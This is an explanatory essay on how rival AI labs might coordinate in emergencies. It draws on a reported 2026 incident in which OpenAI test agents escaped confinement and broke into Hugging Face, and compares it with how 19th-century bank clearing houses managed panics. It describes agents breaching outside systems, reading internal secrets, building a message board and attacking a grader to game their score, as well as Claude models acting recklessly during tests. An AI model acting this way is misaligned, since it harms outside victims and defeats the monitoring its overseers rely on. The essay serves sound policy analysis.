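# Emergency coordination among rival AI labs, and what the bank clearing houses can teach about it

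## What would rival AI labs need to do together in an emergency?

Emergency coordination among AI labs means the steps that competing developers take together when an AI model causes or nearly causes serious harm. These developers are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models are at or near the most capable level. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and nobody normally expects them to help each other. In an emergency, though, one lab may have noticed the danger while another runs the exposed system and a third firm has the fix. Something like this happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped through a flaw in another firm's software and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. Coordination is harder when the companies involved compete for the same customers.

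Preparation for such an emergency is limited. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that AI incidents can cascade across organisations and sectors, and describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Its proposals include standard playbooks for model providers, businesses that deploy the models, and regulators. These would help, but they mostly settle who does what along the supply chain rather than what rival providers should do for each other.

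### What counts as a model incident

A model incident is an event in which an AI model causes or nearly causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a case of misuse from September 2025, when Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Malfunction includes weaknesses that several models share. If the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, works on the products of four companies, all four are exposed as soon as one attacker finds it, whether or not they know. Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. The July break-in is an example, even though the models were only searching for the answers to a test.

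The words "comes close to causing" matter a good deal, because the law draws the line elsewhere. California's statute on frontier models, which AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four parts:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
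- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

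Only the last of these can happen without anyone being hurt or anything being destroyed. The definition probably excludes the attack that Anthropic blocked, along with most near misses. A high threshold may suit a regulator that doesn't want too many trivial reports, but it is far too high for rival labs, because a near miss at one company could warn the others.

### Sharing, reporting and response

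Several large AI developers share safety and security information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In May 2026, the FMF presented *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) at a workshop of the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides distinguish the three activities in the title, which people often confuse.

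| | Timing | Direction | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Two-way or many-way | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After the incident, within a set period | One-way, usually from a company to an authority | Regulators and oversight bodies |
| Incident response | In real time, once somebody has identified the incident | Two-way or many-way | Internal teams and affected parties |

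Reporting is the part with firm deadlines. California gives a developer fifteen days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York will give seventy-two hours once its act takes effect in January 2027. In both states the limit drops to twenty-four hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. These agencies may pass reports on to other parts of government, and each must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Mandatory reporting may have other benefits, but neither statute obliges the agencies to warn other labs. A competitor with the same flaw in its own model might learn of it from a summary many months later, if the summary is detailed enough for the lab to recognise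 the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of the same name (2026) opposes using one notice for both voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting, because companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. The brief would leave near misses and other early signals to voluntary channels, and the FMF told the NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The FMF's members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the requirements narrow, but the point about incentives still seems right.

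The row on response has a gap, because the FMF's brief does not include competitors among the outsiders who may join a developer's own teams during an incident. It lists lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. A rival could perhaps join as an "affected party", but only after the damage had reached it. In the FMF's scheme, the labs learn from each other beforehand, but each mostly handles its own emergency. Stopping work together and repairing a flaw together would both have to happen during the response, where the scheme gives rivals no role.

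### Three joint actions

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists six forms that cooperation between labs could take, including joint testing, shared computing power and common standards. Much of that is work for normal times. In an emergency, the useful actions are sharing threat intelligence, pausing jointly and pooling fixes, which require quite different things of the companies. Suppose, for example, that lab A catches a criminal group using a jailbreak that turns its model into a hacking assistant. The same jailbreak works on the models of labs B and C, and lab B has a filter that would stop it.

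Threat intelligence is information about attacks, attackers, weaknesses or dangerous capabilities that helps others defend themselves. Lab A would tell B and C how the jailbreak works, what it makes possible and which signs of the group to look for in their own records. FMF members have had a voluntary agreement to share such information since March 2025. Lab A loses no product or revenue by sending the message, but it admits to two competitors that its safeguards failed, and it may reveal something about how those safeguards work or create evidence for a later lawsuit. A group that lab A has just locked out can open an account at lab B the same afternoon, so lab A has to send its first warning within hours, even if the warning is incomplete and partly wrong. A warning that took New York's seventy-two hours would be slow, and one that took California's fifteen days would be close to useless.

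A joint pause is an agreement among competing labs to stop specified training, testing or deployment for a time. It makes sense when the danger comes from the work itself, for example when a training method that all three labs use has started to produce models that evade monitoring. It would be an odd response to the jailbreak, except perhaps as a brief withdrawal of the one feature that the criminals were exploiting. In the scheme that Felstead describes, a lab notifies its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and they all stop developing that type of model until they have adequate safety measures. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the benefits as including time for investigation and mitigation, and avoiding escalation. A pause demands much more of the labs than a warning does. Each lab gives up output, revenue and its competitive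 position, and has to trust that the others have really stopped. A pause can probably take a few days to arrange, provided that the labs hold off the dangerous work in the meantime. It is more important that they stop at about the same time, because whoever stops first loses ground to the rest. They also need to know in advance what would end the pause.

A pooled fix is a repair, safeguard or defensive tool that rivals develop or distribute together. Here lab B would give its filter to A and C, or engineers from all three would build a better one. By sharing its filter, lab B would give away work it paid for and lose the chance to advertise, for a while, the only model that resisted the attack. Labs A and C would have to test the filter before relying on it, because a filter tuned to one company's model may fail on another's or block thousands of legitimate users. A crude stopgap might be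 ready in a day or two and a proper repair in weeks. If one lab releases a fix early, attackers can learn from it what to look for in the models that still lack it, so the labs may want to release it together. Lab B would then have to agree to wait, which is somewhat like agreeing to a pause.

### Why competition law matters

All of this requires competitors to agree with one another, and American law can make such agreements illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, according to a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. A literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business. The guide gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which in a sense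 restrains trade between them.

A Section 1 case requires an agreement, which can be written, verbal or inferred by a court from how the companies behave, according to the FTC's page on price fixing. If the price of crude oil jumps and every filling station in town raises its prices the next morning, the owners may simply have reacted to the same news. If they first talked and settled on a common plan, they may have broken the law. Similarly, three labs that each hear of a flaw and decide alone to take a model offline have not made an agreement, but three chief executives who arrange it on a call probably have, even if nobody writes it down. The FTC also warns that a company can raise concerns by publicly announcing that it will end a price war if its rival does the same. A lab that publicly offers to stop if the others stop is not talking about prices, but the offer is similar enough to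 worry its lawyers.

Once there is an agreement, its legality depends largely on which of two tests the court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements among competitors are illegal, and the court "simply proceeds to judgment", in the words of an FTC speech on trade associations, without considering actual effects or business reasons. Filling stations that fix a common price fall under this rule, so their owners cannot argue that the price was fair. People who knowingly join such a scheme risk up to ten years in prison. A company risks a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence.

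The other test is the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Estate agents who pool their home listings are cooperating with direct rivals, but buyers gain a great deal from seeing many brokers' homes in one place. Whether such an agreement is legal therefore depends on its details. The FTC's page on other agreements among competitors describes several antitrust cases against boards of agents that kept certain brokers out of the shared listings. Because the test counts benefits to competition, it is not obvious how much weight a court would give to preventing a disaster, which is a different kind of benefit.

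Shared warnings and pooled fixes look more like the listing service than the price-fixing scheme, but they carry their own risks. The FTC includes capacity and research plans among the topics that can draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them, and a lab can hardly describe a dangerous ability in an unreleased model without revealing something about its research. A joint pause is legally riskier. The FTC treats an agreement to restrict output as just as illegal as direct price fixing. It challenged oil importers who together refused to supply lubricants to Puerto Rico in order to press the legislature to repeal an environmental fee. A safety pause would have a much better motive, but motives are no defense under the per se rule. Felstead thinks a court could readily construe a coordinated pause as an output restriction. According to another article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national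 security, a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing, but its pause would also achieve little.

Many emergency agreements might well survive a court case, but Felstead worries that companies won't risk finding out. He points to 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models but tested only publicly released ones, potentially for fear of regulators. That explanation is a guess, and commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well. Companies do face legal uncertainty, however, because the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. ProMarket reports that the agencies did not open an inquiry into what new guidance should contain until February 2026.

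### Why compare labs with banks?

American banks before 1914 are a useful comparison because they competed for the same depositors but could be harmed by each other's failures. When one bank failed, frightened customers queued at the others as well, and sound banks could be left holding claims on the failed one. There was no central bank to lend to them, so the banks of a city turned to their clearing house, the association that settled members' claims on one another each day. In a panic, members helped each other partly by accepting loan certificates (temporary paper backed by a bank's pledged assets) in place of cash. Frontier labs are also rivals, and no public agency could repair their models for them. It is less clear whether they are as exposed to each other's failures. A run on one bank could spread to its neighbour within hours, while a disaster at one lab might just lead its customers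 to switch to a competitor.

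## How did the response to the Hugging Face break-in unfold?

OpenAI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They also entered other companies' systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it publicly without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out four days later that the agents were its own, although some of its staff had seen related trouble as early as May.

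Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from the 37-page technical report it published on 26 August. OpenAI was investigating its own failure and had reasons to choose its words carefully, but it dated many embarrassing events to the minute, so the timeline is probably reliable.

### The warnings before the break-in

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules of their tests. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. This explanation probably seemed sufficient, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

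OpenAI had another chance on 5 July. Heavy agent activity had knocked out Artifactory, a program from the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the program offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by six minutes past midnight agents were back on the internet.

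By then, two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the agents' messages, one in May and one in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response did not know that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI failed to share this information internally, where competition law was not an obstacle, and rival labs would find sharing harder.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it wrote "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

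The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The table counts the days from then.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents' messages and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an investigation, but the test continues | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 6 before |
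| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 4 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which starts to stop the test | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face link their investigations | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

### Finding the source

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. By then the company had closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and told the police. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download and run) with no restrictions. Both guesses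 were wrong, because the agents were running inside a lab's own tests.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The next alert inside OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and at first nobody connected it with the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the story is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled.

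OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they connected it only when they shared what they had. They might have done so three days sooner if they had exchanged technical traces on 17 July, but that is far from certain. OpenAI had little reason to suspect itself then, and Hugging Face may not yet have found the server name.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in the same day it found out, and told the public a day later. But it had taken a week to notice, a delay that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts at the top of the findings. An agreement to share information can't speed up a warning from a lab that hasn't yet noticed anything wrong.

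Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI's responders began shutting down the test at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and thirty-four minutes after the alert. In that interval the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to find every running copy of its own models, and a competitor would have found it much harder to confirm from outside that OpenAI had stopped them.

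### Who helped whom

Hugging Face did most of the early work alone. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and it first tried frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material included real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face said this let it do in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) reported that the refusals and the Chinese replacement attracted more attention than the attack.

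Mutual aid failed here, although nobody had decided to withhold help. The blocked models might have helped Hugging Face, but safeguards built to stop attackers kept it from using them. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards. It advised other defenders to vet a capable model before an emergency and have it ready on their own infrastructure, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving their systems. This advice is sound for a company with plenty of computing power but less useful for a small one.

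As an easier remedy, labs could vet likely victims before an attack. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme that gives defenders its models for security work, and it had admitted Hugging Face by the time of its public statement on 21 July. The access would have been more useful a week earlier. A lab can't know who the next victim will be, but companies that host other people's models and data are obvious candidates.

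The software repair went through the supplier, JFrog. OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, but the agents then used a different one that neither company knew about. After the break-in, the two companies reproduced the problems together and tested the patches. Willison (2026) noted on 28 July that JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. This is fairly close to a pooled fix, since any rival that runs the same program can install the same update. No lab had to hand its own safeguards to a competitor, which is the awkward part of a pooled fix.

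OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts and published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had first said that the models were hunting for the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June and everything OpenAI did after the alert of 19 July.

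ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. He also asked them to release details of the attack for others to study. Delangue was bargaining with a much larger company after the damage had been done. It would have been better to settle beforehand what a lab owes the victims of its models.

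### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI also slowed its own research. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece, with safety research among the first to be reviewed. The largest step was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release.

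The break-in was only one of the reasons for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It is therefore hard to know how long OpenAI would have paused for the break-in alone.

When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, 38 days after the public statement, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

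No other lab had agreed to pause with OpenAI. In mid-August, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might now release models on different schedules while both prepared to go public. The headline suggests that a lab that pauses alone can look to outsiders as if it has backed down. OpenAI wrote that pausing meant great cost and delays to its research.

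The more lasting change is a rule about alerts. OpenAI now has automated monitors that check its agents' actions and the reasoning they write down as they work. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The fact that it was a hacking test would not have been enough, because the activity that set off the alert was real.

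How well the rule works depends on the monitors. OpenAI says they use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch, and that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but rather generous, since OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. When Anthropic tested its own monitors on past incidents, it found that one type would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as a simulation.

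In late September, OpenAI had to stop again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of its latest models within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) gives a different trigger, an agent that got around internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. It adds that the pause also covered evaluation and the use of tools by the most capable models.

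OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It is not clear when this second pause ended. On 23 October, the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*), which suggests that training had resumed or was about to.

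### What the other labs were told

OpenAI's technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected parties, but mentions no private warning to a rival lab. The Frontier Model Forum's members already had a channel for such a warning through their information-sharing agreement. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had helped notify researchers at other firms about members' publications. OpenAI may have used this channel without saying so, since such messages are confidential. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding details from OpenAI, which hints that at least some of them had not been fully briefed.

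A private warning on 20 July would have given the other labs only one extra day, because OpenAI went public on the 21st. A warning on 6 July would have been far more useful. OpenAI knew by then that agents in a hacking test had been involved in an attack on the software around them, and it told the software's supplier. If it had also told other labs, they could have checked their own tests before the Hugging Face break-in.

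OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own review, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which mentions no earlier private message. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It informed its testing partner and the victims on 27 July, though it could not reach one of them at first. On 30 July it published its account and called on other labs to carry out similar reviews.

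The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. So a warning from one lab led a competitor, within three days, to discover harm that had gone unseen for about three months. This is the best evidence in the episode that such warnings are worth sending. Anthropic had a similar weakness all along, since both labs ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards and trusted that the agents could not get out. The trouble therefore did not spread from OpenAI to Anthropic as a run spreads between banks.

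The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had broken through their confinement, while Anthropic's had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with the testing partner. Anthropic at first cited this difference in calling its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It later took much of that back in a follow-up assessment, concluding that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing their task.

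The quick review had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August as Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first account was incomplete and partly wrong, but publishing it within days was still useful, provided others treated it as provisional.

More disclosures followed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found 19 attempts to hack outsiders in its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These are weaker evidence of escape, because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and never told them to stay off it. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing before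 release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In the week of OpenAI's technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Labs deciding how much to tell their rivals will have noticed these legal demands.

The later cases were mostly less harmful, but some took longer to surface. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. It also lists failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, an outside evaluator, found those attempts and reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first. Transluce thought the tactics resembled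 earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not attribute the attempts with confidence. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

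## How did bank clearing houses act together in a panic?

In July 2026 the labs mostly improvised their response. New York's banks had done much the same in the panic of 1857, but by the end of 1860 they had agreed on a procedure for issuing loan certificates, which they used and revised until 1908.

### Why one bank's failure threatened the others

A bank run happens when many depositors demand their cash at the same time. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps the rest in cash, about 15% according to a banker's 1908 estimate reported in *Clearing House Currency* (Timberlake, 2014). Depositors who arrive early are paid in full, while those who arrive late may wait months or lose some of their money. Anyone who expects a run therefore has a good reason to join it, even if they think the bank is sound. Depositors had no federal insurance until 1933. According to an assessment in the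 Cato Institute's *Are Banks Obsolete*, this insurance sharply reduced the number of runs.

Panics spread because when one bank failed, customers of other banks had no easy way to tell whether their own bank held the same bad loans. Gorton and Tallman (2016), in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, describe the danger as an unravelling, in which depositors run on the weakest bank, then on the next weakest, and so on. Country banks kept part of their reserves on deposit in New York, and if they panicked too, their withdrawals could drain the city's banks of cash. Just before the panic of 1873, seven of New York's fifty banks held between 70 and 80% of all such deposits in the country.

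Banks also owed each other money every day, because their customers paid each other by cheque.

### The daily clearing

*Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* (Hoag 2016) explains clearing with two banks. Bank A's customers write cheques for $100 that end up at bank B, and bank B's customers write cheques for $300 that end up at bank A. Without a clearing house, porters carry $100 across town in one direction and $300 in the other. If the porters meet in one place and swap the cheques, bank B only has to pay bank A the $200 difference.

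The New York Clearing House settled cheques among several dozen banks at once. Clerks went from desk to desk delivering bundles of cheques, which took about ten minutes, and within half an hour or so each bank knew whether it owed money or was due some. The debtors then paid in and the creditors collected, all by three o'clock. By the figures Timberlake cites, these payments came to only 2 to 5% of the value of the cheques. Banks usually paid in currency or in receipts for money stored in a shared vault. These receipts were called clearing house certificates and are easily confused with loan certificates, which were backed by securities rather than cash.

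Clearing saved a great deal of walking between banks, but it exposed every member to the failure of any other. A bank could fail after the morning exchange and before the afternoon payment, leaving a loss with a bank that had never taken a cheque from it. The clearing house would not cover the shortfall, because its constitution made it responsible only for handing out the money it had received.

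### From examination to repayment

Members protected themselves by inspecting each other. An 1884 amendment to the New York clearing house's constitution let its committee examine any member whenever the committee thought this was in the association's interest, and demand securities from that member. In Chicago and St. Louis, an examiner could arrive without notice and ask for all of a bank's books. If the bank ignored his recommendations, the clearing house could suspend or expel it.

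The committee also examined banks facing rumours, often at the banks' request, and published its verdict but not the details. In November 1881 it inspected the Tradesmen's National Bank and told the newspapers that the bank was "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired". Five days later the committee recorded in its private minutes that the bank had weak assets and had made imprudent loans to its own officers, and warned that disaster would surely follow without reform. Gorton and Tallman give both texts. The bank may well have been solvent, so the public statement was perhaps not false, but depositors could not have learned of these problems from it.

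A bank that failed its examination could expect no help. If one bank, or many at once, passed but were short of cash, the next step was to issue loan certificates. The members had to vote to authorise an issue, and then appointed a loan committee of bank officers. In a panic, the committee met every day between the exchange of cheques and the payment of balances, so a bank could find out what it owed that morning and borrow to cover it.

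The bank pledged securities or its customers' promissory notes, and the committee lent it up to 75% of their market value in certificates of large denominations. The bank then paid its balance with the certificates instead of cash, and the banks it owed had to accept them. When the Chemical National Bank refused to take them, the clearing house suspended it for three months. In New York, certificates could be used only to pay these balances. According to Hoag, a member that used them for anything else could be fined $100 for each offence and might lose its membership.

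The borrowing bank paid interest of 6 or 7% a year to whichever bank held the certificate. A holder that owed money at a later clearing could pay with the certificate, and the new holder then received the interest. The rate was fairly ordinary in a panic but high afterwards, so borrowers had a reason to repay as soon as market rates fell.

A borrower had to recover its own certificates to get its securities back. At most clearing houses, these had the borrower's name written on them in ink. Other banks might be holding them and earning 6% interest, so the borrower gave notice that interest would stop on a certain date, after which nobody gained by keeping them. Hoag thinks the holders then probably sent the certificates through the clearing like cheques, though the records are inconclusive.

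### A worked example

Suppose a clearing house has four members, and one of them, the Harbour Bank, owes $1.2 million at this morning's clearing. The bank has $1.5 million of cash in its vault and a queue of depositors waiting to withdraw their money. If it pays its balance in cash, it will have only $0.3 million left for them.

Instead, Harbour pledges securities worth $1.6 million. The loan committee lends 75% of that, or $1.2 million. Harbour pays $0.8 million in certificates to North Bank and $0.4 million to Middle Bank, and keeps all of its cash. At 6% a year, the certificates cost Harbour $6,000 a month, of which North gets $4,000 and Middle gets $2,000. South Bank neither owed nor was owed anything that day, so it holds no certificates.

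Harbour fails a month later despite the cash. The committee sells the securities for $0.9 million and can recover nothing more from the bank. The certificates have a face value of $1.2 million, which leaves a loss of $0.3 million. The surviving members divide this loss in proportion to their capital and surplus, meaning the money each bank's owners put in plus the profits they kept in it.

| Bank | Capital and surplus | Certificates held | Loss if holders bore it alone | Loss under the sharing rule |
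|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $3 million | $0.8 million | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Middle | $1 million | $0.4 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| South | $2 million | none | none | $100,000 |
| Total | $6 million | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |

South loses $100,000 on certificates it never held. Sharing the loss lets North and Middle accept Harbour's paper without first working out whether Harbour is sound, though it may seem unfair to South. It also gives South a strong interest in what the loan committee takes as security.

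These terms are close to New York's. The 75% was a ceiling, and in 1907 the committee issued less on average, with banks pledging $151.7 million for about $101 million of certificates, or roughly two-thirds. At that ratio, Harbour would have had to pledge $1.8 million, and the same fall in prices would have cost the members about $0.19 million. The division by capital and surplus follows the New York rule as Gorton and Tallman describe it. Boston instead charged each bank according to the business it had sent through the clearing over the previous year.

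The $0.3 million loss is the least realistic part. Harbour's securities lose 44% of their value, and a fall of up to 25% would have cost the other members nothing. The president of the New York Clearing House said in 1908 that it had issued about $260 million of certificates on nine occasions without a loss. He was not a neutral witness, but historians have not found a loss in New York either. Gorton (1985) notes in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* that 1907 was apparently the only time that members could not repay their certificates.

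Delay was a more serious risk than loss, because the guarantee did not cover when holders would be paid. The Metropolitan National Bank borrowed more than $7 million in certificates in 1884 and closed for good that November, apparently with most of the certificates still unpaid. The clearing house kept a large block of the pledged railway bonds for most of a year, hoping for a better price, rather than selling them at once to reimburse the holders. The last certificates were not redeemed until September 1886. Hoag found no sign in the minutes and budgets that the members had paid in money to cover the holders in the meantime, or that anybody was paying the holders their interest. In the example, North could have waited nearly two years for its $0.8 million.

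### The other tools

Loan certificates pooled the banks' credit. In 1860 and again in 1873, the New York banks also pooled their cash. They agreed to treat it as a common fund for "mutual aid and protection", and a committee could take cash from members that had plenty and give it to members that were running out. This could help more than certificates did, because a depositor who wanted cash could not use a certificate.

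The banks never pooled their cash again after 1873. According to Hoag, who follows the economist Oliver Sprague's 1910 history, some banks had accepted special deposits that stayed outside the pool, and careful banks felt they were paying for risks others had taken. *Close but not a Central Bank* (Moen and Tallman, 2013) gives a simpler explanation, that the banks with cash got nothing for sharing it. A bank that accepted a certificate at least earned 6% interest. A lab that gives its rivals a working safeguard is in much the same position as those cash-rich banks, so labs may also need some form of payment for sharing their fixes.

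The banks' counterpart to a joint pause was suspension of payments, in which they stopped or limited paying out cash but carried on with most other business. Customers could still pay each other by cheque. In 1873 the New York Clearing House had its members stamp the cheques they certified "Payable through the Clearing House", so holders could deposit them but not cash them. People who needed notes bought them from brokers, and at the worst moments $100 in cash cost $105 in certified cheques.

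Suspension made it easier for banks to keep lending. If banks A and B each lend $100 and neither borrower can take out cash, the borrowers can only write cheques. A cheque from A's borrower to a customer of B cancels an equal cheque in the other direction, and no money leaves either bank. If most of the spending ends up at one bank, though, the others owe it a balance. Banks could pay these balances in loan certificates instead of cash.

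Historians disagree about how far banks coordinated these suspensions. Hoag writes that the banks usually announced them together at the clearing house. Gorton and Tallman write that the clearing house never organised or announced one in this period, although they also quote Sprague's judgement that the stamping rule of 1873 amounted to a partial suspension. Banks needed little persuasion to suspend. Once one or two large banks had stopped paying out cash, nobody brought cash to the others, and any bank that kept paying would run out. Labs face the opposite incentive in a joint pause, because a lab that keeps training gains on those that have stopped.

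Moen and Tallman find that individual depositors suffered most when banks suspended payments, because the big New York banks kept sending reserves to their country correspondents. The suspension also broke the banks' contracts with their customers, although the authorities seldom did anything about it.

During a panic, the banks shared more information with each other and less with the public. Each New York member normally had to publish a weekly statement of its loans, deposits and cash. In a panic, the clearing house published only the members' combined totals and kept secret how much each bank had borrowed in certificates, so that depositors could not pick out the weakest bank.

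Meanwhile, the members could learn a good deal about each other through examinations. A clearing house examiner in Minneapolis pointed out in 1908 that a firm might borrow from several banks, each of which thought its own loan was safe. Only somebody who saw all the books would notice that the firm owed far too much. The problem is fairly similar when a criminal group spreads its work over accounts at three AI labs and none of them sees enough to be alarmed. The examiner's point is probably the best argument in the banking record for sharing threat intelligence. The clearing houses' secrecy is harder to recommend to AI labs. Publicity could destroy a weak bank, but when OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the news led Anthropic to find break-ins of its own.

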